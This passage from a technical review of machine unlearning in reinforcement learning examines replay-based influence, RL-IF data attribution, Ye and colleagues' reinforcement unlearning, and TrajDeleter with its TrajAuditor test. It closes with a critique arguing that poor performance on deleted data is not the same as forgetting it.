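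Recollection gives +0.246. The agent finishes at 0.982 if it draws arm 1 and usually at 0.018 if it draws arm 0, so a small increase in the chance of drawing arm 1 outweighs the slightly smaller update. The signs also differ for full removal, with −0.004 for replay and +0.237 for recollection. An operator using replay would conclude that deleting a rewarded draw of arm 1 made the agent slightly more likely to draw arm 1, but an agent that gathered its own data would end up much less likely to draw it.

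In the main text, Rege attributes the reversal to an unrewarded draw that pushes the agent towards the better arm. This does not fit the update rule, under which a reward of 0 changes nothing. The proof in the appendix uses a rewarded draw and is sound.

Rege proves that, if the agent's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap between recollection and average replay shrinks with the step size η and is at most of the order of η². But for a constant step size, the bound also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. With probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, a step size of 0.001 and 100 rounds remaining, the bound is 0.625, although the replay influence of one observation cannot exceed 0.0025. The true gap may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that over a long run.

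### What a log can reveal

Rege shows that it is impossible in general to work out the recollection influence from replays, even for someone who knows the probability of every possible future under the original agent and can replay all of them with any weight on the deleted observation.

The proof uses two rounds and a single parameter, θ. The interaction in round 1 is always the same, and θ is 0 if the agent learns from it and −1 if it does not. In round 2, the environment returns 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γθ)) and 0 otherwise, where γ is a fixed property of the environment. The returned value becomes the final θ.

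The original agent enters round 2 with θ = 0, so it sees a 1 half the time whatever γ is. Replaying a log always reproduces its recorded outcome, so replay influence is always 0. But an agent that had not learned from round 1 would see a 1 with probability 0.018 if γ is 4, and with probability 0.982 if γ is −4. The two environments produce identical logs and identical replays, so nobody can tell from the logs or replays which probability is right after deleting round 1.

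This environment is unusual because it reacts directly to the agent's parameters. In most reinforcement learning problems, the agent affects its future only through its actions. Rege proves that in those problems logs are sufficient in principle, provided that the operator knows the update rule and the probability of each action, and that the original agent could have produced every future that the changed agent could. The operator reweights each logged future by how much more or less likely the changed agent was to take the logged actions than the original agent.

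In the first bandit, for example, the original agent drew arm 1 in round 2 with probability 0.731, and the changed agent would have drawn it with probability 0.5. Logs with arm 1 therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.731 = 0.68, and logs with arm 0 get a weight of 0.5/0.269 = 1.86. Replaying the logs without round 1 and taking the weighted average gives 0.5, the correct result.

This calculation needs many logs that share the same history up to the deleted observation, but an operator normally has only one. Over a long run the weights also multiply, so a few logs can dominate the average. The method fails if the environment reacts to the agent in some other, unknown way, for example if an app's reputation affects who signs up.

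### Scoring records within one round

Deep networks have too many parameters to list all the possible futures. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by looking at one training round at a time. The paper studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that alternates between gathering a batch of records with the current policy and updating the policy on that batch. The batch is fixed within a round, so the agent's changing behaviour does not affect it.

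Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and an advantage estimate, which is how much better the action seemed than the agent's average. To score record i, they add up

∇f(θ_j) · ∇L(θ_j, z_i)

over the update steps j that used it. L is the PPO objective and f is the quantity of interest, for example an approximation to the agent's return. The product is positive when learning from the record also increases f.

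In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the records scored as most harmful tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign. Filtering out harmful records in each round let agents match standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, depending on the task.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", which limits the scores' use for deletion. A score describes how a record affected the policy within one round, not how the final agent would have turned out without it. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from LunarLander, a simulated landing task, of records that looked harmful in the short term but improved the agent in the long run.

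### Following a record through later rounds

To estimate the record's long-run effect, Liu and colleagues first calculate how the parameters would shift if the update step that used the record had given it slightly less weight. They then carry this shift forward, one update at a time. The shift affects later parameters in two ways, which they call the optimization effect and the sampling effect.

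The optimization effect arises because each update starts from the parameters that the previous one left. The sampling effect arises because the shifted policy gathers different data in later rounds. Let Δ_t^(j) be the shift after update j of round t, and Δ_t^(0) the shift at the start of that round, when the agent gathers its data. If the agent used record z* in a minibatch of b records with step size η, the shift begins as

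Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(θ, z*),

where ℓ is the training loss. For the rest of that round the data is already fixed, so only the optimization effect applies:

Δ_t^(j) = A_t^(j) Δ_t^(j−1).

In later rounds both apply:

Δ_t^(j) = A_t^(j) Δ_t^(j−1) + B_t^(j) Δ_t^(0).

The matrix A = I − (η/b)H, where H is the curvature of the loss summed over the minibatch, describes how an update enlarges or shrinks an existing shift. The matrix B = −(η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ, summed over the records x in the minibatch, describes how the average update changes when some records become more likely and others less. Here P(x) is the probability of gathering x under the current policy. The estimate of the record's influence is ∇f · Δ at the end of training. Setting B to zero takes less compute but includes only the optimization effect.

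Hu and colleagues had pointed out that nobody can differentiate through a random draw. The second matrix avoids this problem by using the derivative of the draw's probability. In practice, Liu and colleagues replace P with the policy's probability of the action in a given state. This ignores that a changed policy also visits different states, so their estimate covers only part of the sampling effect.

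### The test on Ant and HalfCheetah

The researchers tested the estimates on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that learn to move. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, they retrained the agent 32 times without that subset, letting the changed policy gather new data. They compared the average change in the target with the sum of the estimated influences of the removed samples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if the estimates rank the subsets correctly and about 0 if the estimated ranking is unrelated to the actual one.

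| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| Gradient similarity, without later training | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following the disturbance through later updates clearly helped, but adding the sampling effect made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the version without the sampling effect, which takes less computation, is often good enough. However, the test covered only two consecutive rounds, while their full training runs on these robots had 500. Removing a sample could change the data of at most one later round, so the test provides little evidence about whether the effect of new data accumulates over a whole training run.

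They also prove a bound under which the sampling effect stays small relative to the optimization effect over many rounds. The bound assumes that the step size falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the removal, and that the product of the initial step size, the curvature and the number of updates per round is below 1. By their measurements, Ant had a step size of 0.0001 and a curvature of 2,400. With at least 20 updates per round, the product is at least 4.8, so the bound does not cover Ant.

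The result was different in FrozenLake, where the researchers removed single samples, again over two rounds. Estimates that included the sampling effect had a correlation of 0.687 with actual retraining, compared with 0.461 for estimates that left it out. The second figure has a standard error of 0.161, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The step size in FrozenLake was 50 times that used for the robots, which fits Rege's result that replay is most reliable when steps are small. Liu and colleagues do not determine when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

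### Deleting by an estimate with a correlation of 0.2

With a correlation of 0.2, an estimate is weak evidence about the effect of any particular deletion. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, comparing the estimates for two subsets would correctly identify the one with the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Using such estimates to correct an agent could do more harm than good. Suppose the estimated effects vary as much from subset to subset as the true ones, and the correlation between them is 0.2. Correcting for the full estimates would leave errors with 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the variance of the true effects. Measured by the standard deviation, the corrected agents would be about 26% further from the retrained agents than uncorrected ones. Scaling the estimates down to a fifth would avoid this, but would reduce the error by only 2% compared with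 no correction. The right scale also can't be determined from a rank correlation, which stays the same if every estimate is ten times too large.

Filtering can succeed with such weak estimates because it only has to be right slightly more often than wrong over thousands of records. Liu and colleagues' filter matched the performance of standard training with 42.8% less gathered data on average. A deletion request names particular records, and small average gains elsewhere do not make up for errors on the named ones.

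Much better scores are possible when the data is fixed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) scored 0.96 for an image classifier after removing a random 1% of its training data, while the best earlier methods scored about 0.25. It works backwards through the whole of training to calculate the exact effect of slightly changing each example's weight. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution, reached similar scores when fine-tuning a language model. By the same bell-curve calculation, a method that scores 0.96 would order about 91% of pairs correctly.

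The comparison is somewhat unfair to RL-IF. Ilyas and Engstrom hold all the randomness of training fixed, so a perfect estimate could score 1. An agent that gathers new data gets different results each time, and even an average over 32 runs contains noise that no estimate could predict. Nobody has established the highest achievable score on Ant or HalfCheetah.

Part of the shortfall may come from the optimizer. Liu and colleagues derive their estimate for plain gradient descent, but in their main experiments they trained both robots with Adam, which adapts the step size of each parameter. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) uses an estimate designed for AdamW, a close relative of Adam, to correct a major source of attribution error in supervised learning. The paper leaves open whether its findings apply to reinforcement learning.

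In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) showed that deletion by estimates can work for image classifiers. They predicted what a retrained model would output on the forget set and on a sample of the retained data, then fine-tuned the original model to match those predictions. The resulting models came close to retrained ones. The method depends on the quality of the predictions, but deletion stopped improving much while the datamodeling score, which measures that quality, was still rising. A near-perfect score may therefore be unnecessary.

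The most accurate predictions came from training between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random parts of the dataset. A faster estimator worked less well but used a thousandth of the computation. All those models could share one fixed dataset. To predict in the same way whether an agent would collect a removed observation again, an operator would have to let each retrained agent gather its own data.

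## Making an agent forget an environment

Exact deletion and data attribution both use the retrained agent as their standard. Ye, Zhu and colleagues use a different one in *Reinforcement Unlearning* (December 2023), the paper that introduced the idea. They consider an environment forgotten when the agent performs badly there and as well as before everywhere else. They describe their aim as eliminating the environment's influence, which would be removal, but their methods suppress behaviour by training the agent to act in a certain way.

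### Forgetting as poor performance

An agent has trained in several environments, such as twenty mazes, that share the same states and actions but differ in rewards and in where each action leads. The owner of one environment then withdraws it. Ye and colleagues give the example of a navigation agent that learned the locations of restricted areas from street photographs. In a recommender system, they treat each user as an environment, so forgetting an environment means forgetting a user.

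Let Q_π(s) be the list of values that policy π gives to the available actions in state s. Unlearning should find a new policy π′ that minimises

‖Q_π′(s)‖∞ for states s in the forgotten environment, and

‖Q_π′(s) − Q_π(s)‖∞ for all other states.

Ye and colleagues define ‖x‖∞ as the largest entry of x, so the first objective lowers the value of the agent's highest-valued action. In the second objective, ‖x‖∞ has to mean the largest absolute difference. Otherwise the agent could satisfy that objective by lowering its values everywhere.

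They justify the definition with the common-sense observation that people who know a place well find things there quickly, and people who have forgotten it do not. They also cite *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) for the view that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application. They accept that their definition may not match retraining, and attribute the difference to the sequential, dynamic nature of reinforcement learning. That reason is weak, because Nguyen-Tang and Arora's work on exact unlearning later defined the retrained standard for this kind of agent.

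A better reason comes from the attack they want to prevent, in which somebody works out the layout of the environment by watching the agent act. An agent that moves efficiently through a building can reveal where the walls are, even if it never trained there. Making the agent move badly is a sensible defence against this attack.

### Lowering the agent's values

Decremental reinforcement learning begins by sending the agent back into the environment to collect new experience. The agent acts at random, because its trained policy would reach the goal quickly and record too little. The model's owner then fine-tunes the agent to minimise

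E[‖Q_π′(s)‖∞] + E[‖Q_π′(s) − Q_π(s)‖∞],

where the first average covers states in the forgotten environment and the second covers states elsewhere.

Suppose the agent values going up at 6, right at 5, down at 2 and left at 1, so it goes up. The first term lowers the 6 until it drops below 5, and the agent switches to going right. The term keeps lowering whichever value is highest until all four are about equal and the agent has little preference among them.

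The first term doesn't specify how badly the agent should perform. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) reports the same weakness in gradient ascent. In one test, gradient ascent lowered a robot policy's task success from 0.76 to 0.54 and left the policy far from one trained without the deleted user's data.

The second term covers only a sample of states because there are too many to check them all. It also conflicts with the first term wherever two environments contain states that look alike to the agent, because lowering a value in one environment also lowers it in the other. Ye and colleagues call this over-unlearning. They add that the second term may take effect only after the first has done damage.

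### Teaching the agent a false map

Environment poisoning changes the transitions an agent learns from but not its goal. The model's owner alters these transitions, for example by adding fake obstacles to a maze, so that the agent observes a false next state after it acts. The agent still tries to collect as much reward as it can, but it learns a policy for the altered environment instead of the original.

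Choosing the alterations is a reinforcement learning problem of its own. A second learner, the poisoner, treats the agent's current policy as its state and a change to the maze as its action. In each round the poisoner changes the maze, the agent learns a new policy there, and the poisoner receives the reward

λ₁ Δ(π_i, π′) + λ₂ Σ_s Σ_a π_i(s, a) r(s, a).

Δ measures how much the agent's choices in the forgotten environment have changed, the double sum measures the reward the agent collects in the other environments, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. The poisoner updates its strategy and picks the next change. Because Δ counts any change of policy, the poisoner would also earn a reward if the agent switched between two equally short routes.

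Both methods need either access to the environment after its owner has withdrawn it or stored samples labelled by environment. If a homeowner asked a company to forget her home, the first option would require sending the robot back there, which she might not expect.

### Forgetting a single trajectory

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues adapt both methods to an agent that has trained in one environment and must forget one trajectory, τ. The new policy should minimise the average of Q_π′(s, a) over the state-action pairs in τ and keep the values of all other pairs unchanged. The agent then prefers other actions in the states along τ. These actions lead it to other states, so it seldom repeats the trajectory. In a grid-world test, the agent collected less reward along τ and still did well along the other trajectories.

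This makes the trajectory unlikely to happen again, but does not undo what the agent learned from it. The method also has trouble when trajectories overlap. The left/right agent's four left runs all consist of the same action in the same state, so lowering the value of the run that returned 10 also lowers the value of the other three, whereas an agent retrained without that run would have kept going left.

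### What the experiments found

The three main tasks were a grid world, a simulated household called VirtualHome, and MazeExplorer, a 3D maze in which the agent collects keys. Ye and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. In the grid world, decremental learning raised the average number of steps the agent needed in the forgotten environment from 19.34 to 55.8, and lowered its reward from −44 to −273.5. Poisoning had a similar effect. Performance barely changed in the other environments, although decremental learning disturbed it in a few. Results in the other two tasks followed the same pattern.

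The researchers compared these methods with two kinds of retraining. The first retrained an agent without the environment to be forgotten. This agent performed almost as well there as the original, which they count as a failure to forget. The second retrained on all the stored samples but reversed the sign of the training loss on those from the environment to be forgotten. The resulting agent performed much worse there, as intended, but it cannot serve as a reference for an agent retrained without the deleted data, because it learned from that data. Each kind of retraining took about 200 seconds to remove one environment out of twenty, while decremental learning and poisoning each took about 20 seconds.

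For the recommender, Ye and colleagues used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. Recommendation accuracy for the forgotten user fell from 92.07% to 68.63% with decremental learning and to 64.41% with poisoning. Accuracy for the remaining users changed by no more than one percentage point. Ye and colleagues expected poisoning to do less damage elsewhere than decremental learning, but the remaining users' average reward fell from 39.9 to 37.17 with poisoning and to 38.82 with decremental learning.

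They interpreted the lower accuracy for the forgotten user, 64% to 69%, as a shift to random recommendations. However, the network only decides whether to recommend a given film, so random choices would be right half the time. They did not retrain a recommender without that user, so it is unclear whether this accuracy is better or worse than it would be for a user the system had never trained on.

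Ye and colleagues also tested a simulated aircraft landing, where the number of collisions tripled after unlearning. They conclude that safety-critical uses call for extreme caution. The increase in collisions follows from their definition of unlearning, which requires the agent to perform badly at landing.

### Reconstructing the environment from behaviour

Ye and colleagues check whether an agent has forgotten an environment by using environment inference, which tries to reconstruct the environment from the agent's actions. They adapted it from an attack that Pan, Wang and colleagues published in *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019). The attacker knows the possible states, actions and rewards, and can see which action the agent chooses in each state. The attack starts with a set of random maps, finds the best policy for each, and measures how closely that policy agrees with the agent's choices.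 It keeps the maps whose policies agree best, combines pairs of them, makes small random changes and repeats the process. Pan and colleagues recovered an average of 95.83% of the floor plans from one type of agent.

In a 5 × 5 grid world, Ye and colleagues' version recovered about 50% of the map before decremental unlearning and 20% afterwards. They call this clear evidence of success, but that reading has several problems.

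The search finds a map on which the agent's behaviour would be optimal, so it works only if the agent acts to earn high reward. Once the agent has learned to perform badly, the search will return a wrong map, even if the network still holds everything it learned about the right one. Pan and colleagues designed the attack for well-trained agents and warned that more than one environment can explain the same behaviour.

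The test also lacks a control, because Ye and colleagues did not apply it to the agent they had retrained without the environment. That agent performed almost as well there as the original, so the search would probably have recovered about as much of the map from it. The test would then have wrongly indicated that the agent remembered an environment in which it had never trained.

The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what score random guessing would get. If nearly every square is either free or blocked, a random map would match about half of them, which is no worse than the score before unlearning. A score of 20% would then be well below chance, and swapping free and blocked squares would raise it to about 80%.

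Pan and colleagues' opening example separates memory from skill more clearly. They removed all the obstacles from a grid world, and the agent still followed its old route to the goal. An operator could run the same test after a deletion to see whether the agent still walks around obstacles that are no longer there.

### Why poor performance is not ignorance

Ye and colleagues explain that the retrained agent did well in a maze it had never seen because it had learned from the other mazes to avoid obstacles and head for the target, which works in most mazes. They also tested their unlearned agents in five mazes that had not been part of training, and those agents still performed well. An agent that does well in unfamiliar mazes but badly in the one it has supposedly forgotten must still be responding to something specific to that maze.

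How much poor performance in an environment differs from ignorance of it depends on how well the agent generalises. In *Data Duplication*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) removed an environment and its duplicate in a grid-world experiment. They used DQN and DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. The table gives average rewards in the forgotten environment and in a new one where no agent had trained.

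| Agent | DQN, forgotten | DQN, new | DDPG, forgotten | DDPG, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.4 | 48.4 | 48.9 | 45.3 |
| Retrained without the environment | 50.7 | 43.9 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| Decremental learning | 43.6 | 43.4 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| Poisoning | 42.9 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 41.0 |

With DQN, the unlearned agents scored about seven points less in the forgotten environment than the retrained agent. With DDPG the gap was only two or three points, because the retrained agent also did poorly there. The researchers attribute this to weaker generalisation.

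In the DQN columns, the unlearned agents earned about the same in the forgotten environment as in the new one, but this does not support the 2023 definition. The retrained agent, which had seen neither environment, earned 50.7 in the forgotten one and 43.9 in the new one. The forgotten environment was evidently easier for an agent with that training, so an agent that had never seen it would have done better there than the unlearned agents did.

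Unusually bad behaviour can also reveal that a deletion took place. Kurmanji and colleagues, whom Ye and colleagues cite in support of their definition, want the highest possible error on the forget set when the purpose is to remove a bias or to clear up confusion from mislabelled data. When the purpose is privacy, they want the error to be only as high as a retrained model's, because unusually poor performance on an example can show that somebody deleted it. Anyone who could test the unlearned agent in all twenty mazes could probably identify the withdrawn maze by the agent's poor performance there.

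Ye and colleagues address a related worry, that an attacker who knew the agent was minimising reward could reconstruct the environment. They say that randomness in the agent's choices would obscure the layout, as would the altered transitions in the case of poisoning. That may be so, but neither hides that the agent does badly in one particular environment.

Kurmanji and colleagues' remedy is to save copies of the model during unlearning and go back to the one whose error on the forget set is closest to a reference level, estimated from similar examples the model never trained on. An operator could do the same with an agent, keeping the copy that performs about as well in the forgotten maze as in comparable unfamiliar ones. In the 2023 grid world, where agents coped well with unfamiliar mazes, this would mean stopping long before the agent needed 55.8 steps.

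One of Ye and colleagues' own measures, "forget quality", uses the ignorant agent as a standard. It is based on the average probability the agent gives to wrong actions, divided by the probability it gives to the correct action, the one that brings it closer to the target. A statistical test compares these ratios with those of a "retained" agent, and a close match counts as strong forgetting.

They use "retained" for both of their retrained baselines. If they compared the unlearned agent with the ordinary baseline, a close match is hard to reconcile with the near tripling of steps, because the ordinary baseline still found its way efficiently. A match with the baseline trained on a reversed loss would show only that the unlearned agent resembles another agent trained to fail.

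### Objections and later work

Nguyen-Tang and Arora object that this approach removes a whole environment, when a deletion request usually concerns one user's episodes within a shared environment. This is partly unfair, because the work also includes a single-trajectory variant and a recommender in which each user is an environment. They also object, correctly, that the work offers no theoretical guarantee. Ye and colleagues analyse whether their training objectives converge, but a loss can converge while the deleted data still influences the agent. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call the work approximate unlearning, which is generous, since the retrained agent is a failure by Ye and colleagues' standard.

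Ye and colleagues kept their definition in the 2025 experiments, which showed how an attacker could abuse it. The attacker uploads a near-copy of someone else's environment to a shared repository, waits for a company to train an agent on both, and then asks the company to make the agent forget the copy. The agent's reward in the original environment fell from 53.55 to 47.55 with decremental learning and to 48.67 with poisoning, but only to 51.53 with retraining.

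The experiments also suggest a practical argument for the definition. If a retrained agent still does well in an environment that its owner has withdrawn, the owner may accuse the company of never deleting it. Making the agent fail there would avoid the accusation, although a record of the retraining would be better evidence of deletion.

In *TrajDeleter*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2024) also treat poor performance as the sign of forgetting, but they apply it to trajectories in a fixed dataset and want the resulting agent to behave like one trained without those trajectories. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) drops poor performance as a goal and values methods that let the agent still complete the task after it stops repeating a given sequence of actions. In *TOUR*, a benchmark for deletion from fixed datasets, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent can appear to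 have forgotten a trajectory because its policy has collapsed.

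## TrajDeleter: deleting trajectories from an offline agent

A hospital that trains an agent to recommend treatments cannot let it experiment on patients, so the agent learns offline. If a patient later withdraws her records, the hospital has to delete her trajectories from the trained agent. TrajDeleter, by Gong and colleagues, was the first method to do this. Its stated aim is influence removal. Like Ye and colleagues' methods, however, it trains the agent to act badly, in this case in the states that the deleted trajectories passed through.

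### Why earlier methods fail offline

Ye and colleagues' environment poisoning works by altering the environment, so it doesn't apply to an offline agent, which trains only on records. An operator can still change those records. Gong and colleagues tested a method that replaces every reward in the forget set with a random number between the lowest and highest rewards in the dataset, then trains the original agent a little longer.

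With this method, the agent still learns from the deleted trajectories, but with false rewards, whereas a retrained agent would not learn from them at all. Some of the false rewards are higher than the true ones, which reinforces the actions the operator wants the agent to forget. Returns did not drop much on two of the three simulated robots tested. On the other, Walker2D, they fell about a third below those of retrained agents, and with one learning algorithm they dropped from more than 4,100 to about 1,400.

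Assigning the worst possible reward would at least discourage the recorded actions consistently. Gong and colleagues rejected this because it could harm the agent's performance, though they don't report testing it. Their concern is reasonable because an offline agent estimates a state's value partly from the value of the next state, so a false low reward also lowers the estimates for earlier states and for similar states in the retain set.

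The simplest alternative is to continue training on the retain set alone. This avoids false rewards, but it doesn't actively remove what the agent learned from the deleted data.

### The two phases

TrajDeleter works on agents with a policy network π and a value network Q. The forgetting phase starts with a copy of the trained policy, π′, and adjusts it to maximise

E[Q_π′(s, π′(s))] over states s in the retain set − λ E[Q_π′(s, π′(s))] over states s in the forget set.

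The agent therefore learns to maximise reward in retained states and minimise it in forgotten ones. The constant λ, set to 1 in the main experiments, balances these two goals. Gong and colleagues include the first term because training the agent only to lower the value on the forget set can make its performance collapse.

At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of trajectories from each set and calculates each action's advantage over the policy's average in that state. It makes high-advantage actions more likely in retained states and less likely in forgotten ones. It then updates the value network to fit the new policy, using recorded rewards from both sets. The value network therefore keeps training on the data it should forget throughout the 8,000 steps of this phase.

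The convergence phase lasts 2,000 steps and uses only the retain set. It trains the value network to minimise

E[‖Q_π′(s, a) − Q_π(s, a)‖] over state-action pairs in the retain set,

together with the usual error in predicting rewards, and it moves the policy towards actions with a high advantage. Q_π is the value function of the original agent, which stays fixed. This phase repairs the damage that the forgetting phase does to the agent's general performance.

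The left/right agent has only one state, which appears in both sets, so with λ = 1 the two terms of the forgetting objective cancel and the agent keeps going left. With λ = 1.5 the second term outweighs the first and the agent goes right. In the convergence phase, the retained returns pull the estimate for left towards 8.67 and the original agent's estimate pulls it towards 9. The estimate settles between the two, and the agent goes left again. A retrained agent would also go left, but its estimate would be exactly 8.67, so anything above that comes from the deleted run.

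### What the convergence theorem covers

Gong and colleagues support the second phase with a theorem adapted from earlier work on value estimation. It assumes that the dataset covers the environment well, in the sense that no policy visits any state more than C times as often as that state appears in the data. They also assume that the original policy is close to the best possible one. After k rounds of training, the agent's values then differ from the best possible values by at most

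((1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)) √(2ACε) + γ^k R_max/(1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, A is the number of available actions, ε is the error in estimating values and R_max is the largest reward. With training, the first term approaches a fixed limit, which is 100√(2ACε) when γ is 0.99. The second term reflects a bad starting point and shrinks to zero. Enough further training therefore makes the agent perform nearly as well as possible, whatever state the forgetting phase leaves it in, provided that the data is broad and the errors are very small.

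The bound does not apply to the robots in the experiments, because their actions are continuous and A is therefore infinite. It also cannot show whether trajectories were deleted, because the best possible values depend on the environment, not on which trajectories the agent learned from. An agent that had forgotten nothing could satisfy the bound too.

Taken literally, the theorem works against the forgetting phase, because its bound covers every state, including those in the forget set, so a fully converged agent would perform well there again. But when Gong and colleagues extended the convergence phase to as many as 10,000 steps, their test for forgetting gave much the same results.

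### TrajAuditor

That test is TrajAuditor, which the researchers built because they knew of no established way to check such a deletion. They first tried prediction error, which often reveals training data in supervised learning, but agents retrained without 10% to 20% of the trajectories predicted the missing ones about as well as those they had trained on. For the Hopper robot, the average errors were the same to one decimal place.

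TrajAuditor compares value estimates instead. It starts from the original agent, which certainly trained on the trajectory in question, and creates five "shadow agents" by training copies of it for another 5,000 steps each on the full dataset. For every state along the trajectory, each shadow agent chooses an action and estimates its value, producing a list of values. The auditor does this four times with small random changes to the states, giving 20 lists for each trajectory.

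The auditor then averages the 20 lists and measures how far each one lies from the average. It measures the same distance for the unlearned agent's list and applies Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers. For example, if the shadow agents' distances run from 2 to 4, an unlearned agent at a distance of 3 looks like an agent that trained on the trajectory, so the auditor concludes that the trajectory still influences it. An unlearned agent at a distance of 15 would be an outlier, and the auditor would conclude that it has forgotten the trajectory.

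Gong and colleagues tested TrajAuditor on retrained agents, because they knew which trajectories those agents had trained on. When TrajAuditor classified a trajectory as part of an agent's training data, it was correct 98.9% of the time. But it identified only 80.3% of the trajectories that the agents had trained on, so it would wrongly classify about a fifth of remembered trajectories as forgotten. An earlier auditor, which trains its shadow agents from scratch, was less accurate and took far longer. TrajAuditor's shadow agents still need 25,000 training steps in total, two and a half times as many as the deletion itself.

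### Results on three simulated robots

The experiments used three robots that learn to move forward as fast as possible: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D and Half-Cheetah. Each dataset held about two million steps from both expert and mediocre policies. The researchers trained agents with six offline algorithms (BEAR, BCQ, CQL, IQL, PLAS-P and TD3PlusBC) and deleted 1% or 5% of the data. The table gives the share of deleted trajectories that TrajAuditor still detected, averaged over the algorithms and both deletion sizes.

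| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| More training on the retain set | 73.8% | 49.2% | 60.1% |
| Random rewards | 51.6% | 27.7% | 33.2% |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

By this measure, TrajDeleter made the agents forget between 90% and 99.5% of the deleted trajectories. It took a little over three minutes, about 1.5% as long as retraining, which took more than three hours.

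Nearly all the failures came from PLAS-P. On Hopper and Walker2D, TrajAuditor still detected 40% to 61% of the deleted trajectories in PLAS-P agents. The more likely explanation is that the deletion had little effect. PLAS-P chooses actions through a model fitted to the recorded ones, which may limit how far the forgetting phase can change its policy. Gong and colleagues instead suggest that the auditor was inaccurate, because it recognised only 54% of the training trajectories for PLAS-P in one Hopper test. But if the auditor missed trajectories that still influenced the agent, the detection rate would be too low, and the deletion would look more successful than it was.

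The unlearned agents performed well in ordinary runs. The next table gives returns averaged over the six algorithms.

| Robot | Original | Retrained without 1% | TrajDeleter, 1% | Retrained without 5% | TrajDeleter, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,352 | 3,284 | 3,384 | 3,267 | 3,426 |
| Half-Cheetah | 6,131 | 5,706 | 6,030 | 5,962 | 6,071 |
| Walker2D | 3,802 | 3,702 | 3,702 | 3,702 | 3,788 |

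Gong and colleagues report average differences of 0.9% to 2.2% between the unlearned and retrained agents. The returns they list differ by up to 5.7%, and the unlearned agents always do at least as well as the retrained ones.

The TrajDeleter paper also reports an experiment in which agents learned and unlearned the same trajectories up to ten times, and it found no lasting damage. However, every round of learning lasted a million steps, which could have repaired most of the harm from the 10,000 steps of unlearning before it. A company that receives many deletion requests in a row would not retrain in between.

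### An agent that does worse than a retrained one

Like Ye and colleagues' methods, the forgetting phase equates forgetting with poor performance, and trains the agent to do as badly as possible in the forgotten states. The experiments give little reason to expect a retrained agent to do badly there. The deleted trajectories came from the same policies as the retained ones, so the retain set contained plenty of similar experience. Retrained agents earned nearly as much as the originals, and their prediction errors were no higher on trajectories they had never seen. An agent that matched them would hardly change its behaviour in the forgotten states.

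TrajAuditor cannot detect this problem because it only tests whether an agent differs from agents trained on the data. An agent whose values are far too low differs from them as clearly as one that was never trained on the data. Excluding PLAS-P, TrajAuditor detected fewer deleted trajectories after TrajDeleter than after retraining in 13 of 30 settings, and more in only one. The differences are small, but they cannot reflect more complete forgetting, because the retrained agents were never trained on the deleted data.

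The objective also has no stopping criterion. With 5% of the data deleted, TrajAuditor detected 78% of the deleted trajectories in Hopper agents after 2,000 forgetting steps, 52% after 4,000 and 9% after 6,000. The agent's values might match a retrained agent's at any point in this process. Gong and colleagues recommend more forgetting steps because the detection rate keeps falling, but that is the wrong criterion if the aim is to match retraining.

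A better test would directly compare the unlearned agent with retrained ones, as *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) does for robots that learn by copying demonstrations. It measures how much the unlearned and retrained policies' actions differ in the same states, and compares this with how much independently retrained policies differ from each other. If the first difference is no larger than the second, the unlearned policy matches retraining as closely as can be expected.

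The convergence phase makes part of the gap less visible in ordinary runs but does not close it. When the researchers left the phase out, average returns fell by about 1,300 for Hopper and 500 for Walker2D, although they rose slightly for Half-Cheetah. TrajAuditor's detection rate on the deleted trajectories changed by at most half a percentage point. The agent's values in the forgotten states therefore remain abnormal enough to pass the test even with the phase.

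It also introduces an error in the opposite direction. In retained states, it trains the agent to match the original agent's value function, which still carries the influence of the deleted trajectories. The returns are consistent with this. In five of the six comparisons in the table, the unlearned agents' returns were closer to those of the original agents than to those of the retrained ones, but this is weak evidence because returns varied a lot between runs. Training on retained states that resemble forgotten ones can also bring back the behaviour that the first phase suppressed.

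Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, used membership inference to measure how far several methods fall short of true unlearning on images and text. Methods with mathematical guarantees performed well. Gradient ascent on the forget set left clear traces of the deleted data, whether or not it was alternated with ordinary training, and so did further training on the retain set alone. Although these tests were outside reinforcement learning, TrajDeleter combines similar steps, which gives further reason to doubt that it fully removes the influence of deleted trajectories.

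Gong and colleagues accept that poor performance on a trajectory does not prove that the agent has forgotten it, and say that their conclusions depend on TrajAuditor. Pan and colleagues add in *TOUR* that one membership test can miss data that another detects.

### Safe-RULE: unlearning poisoned data

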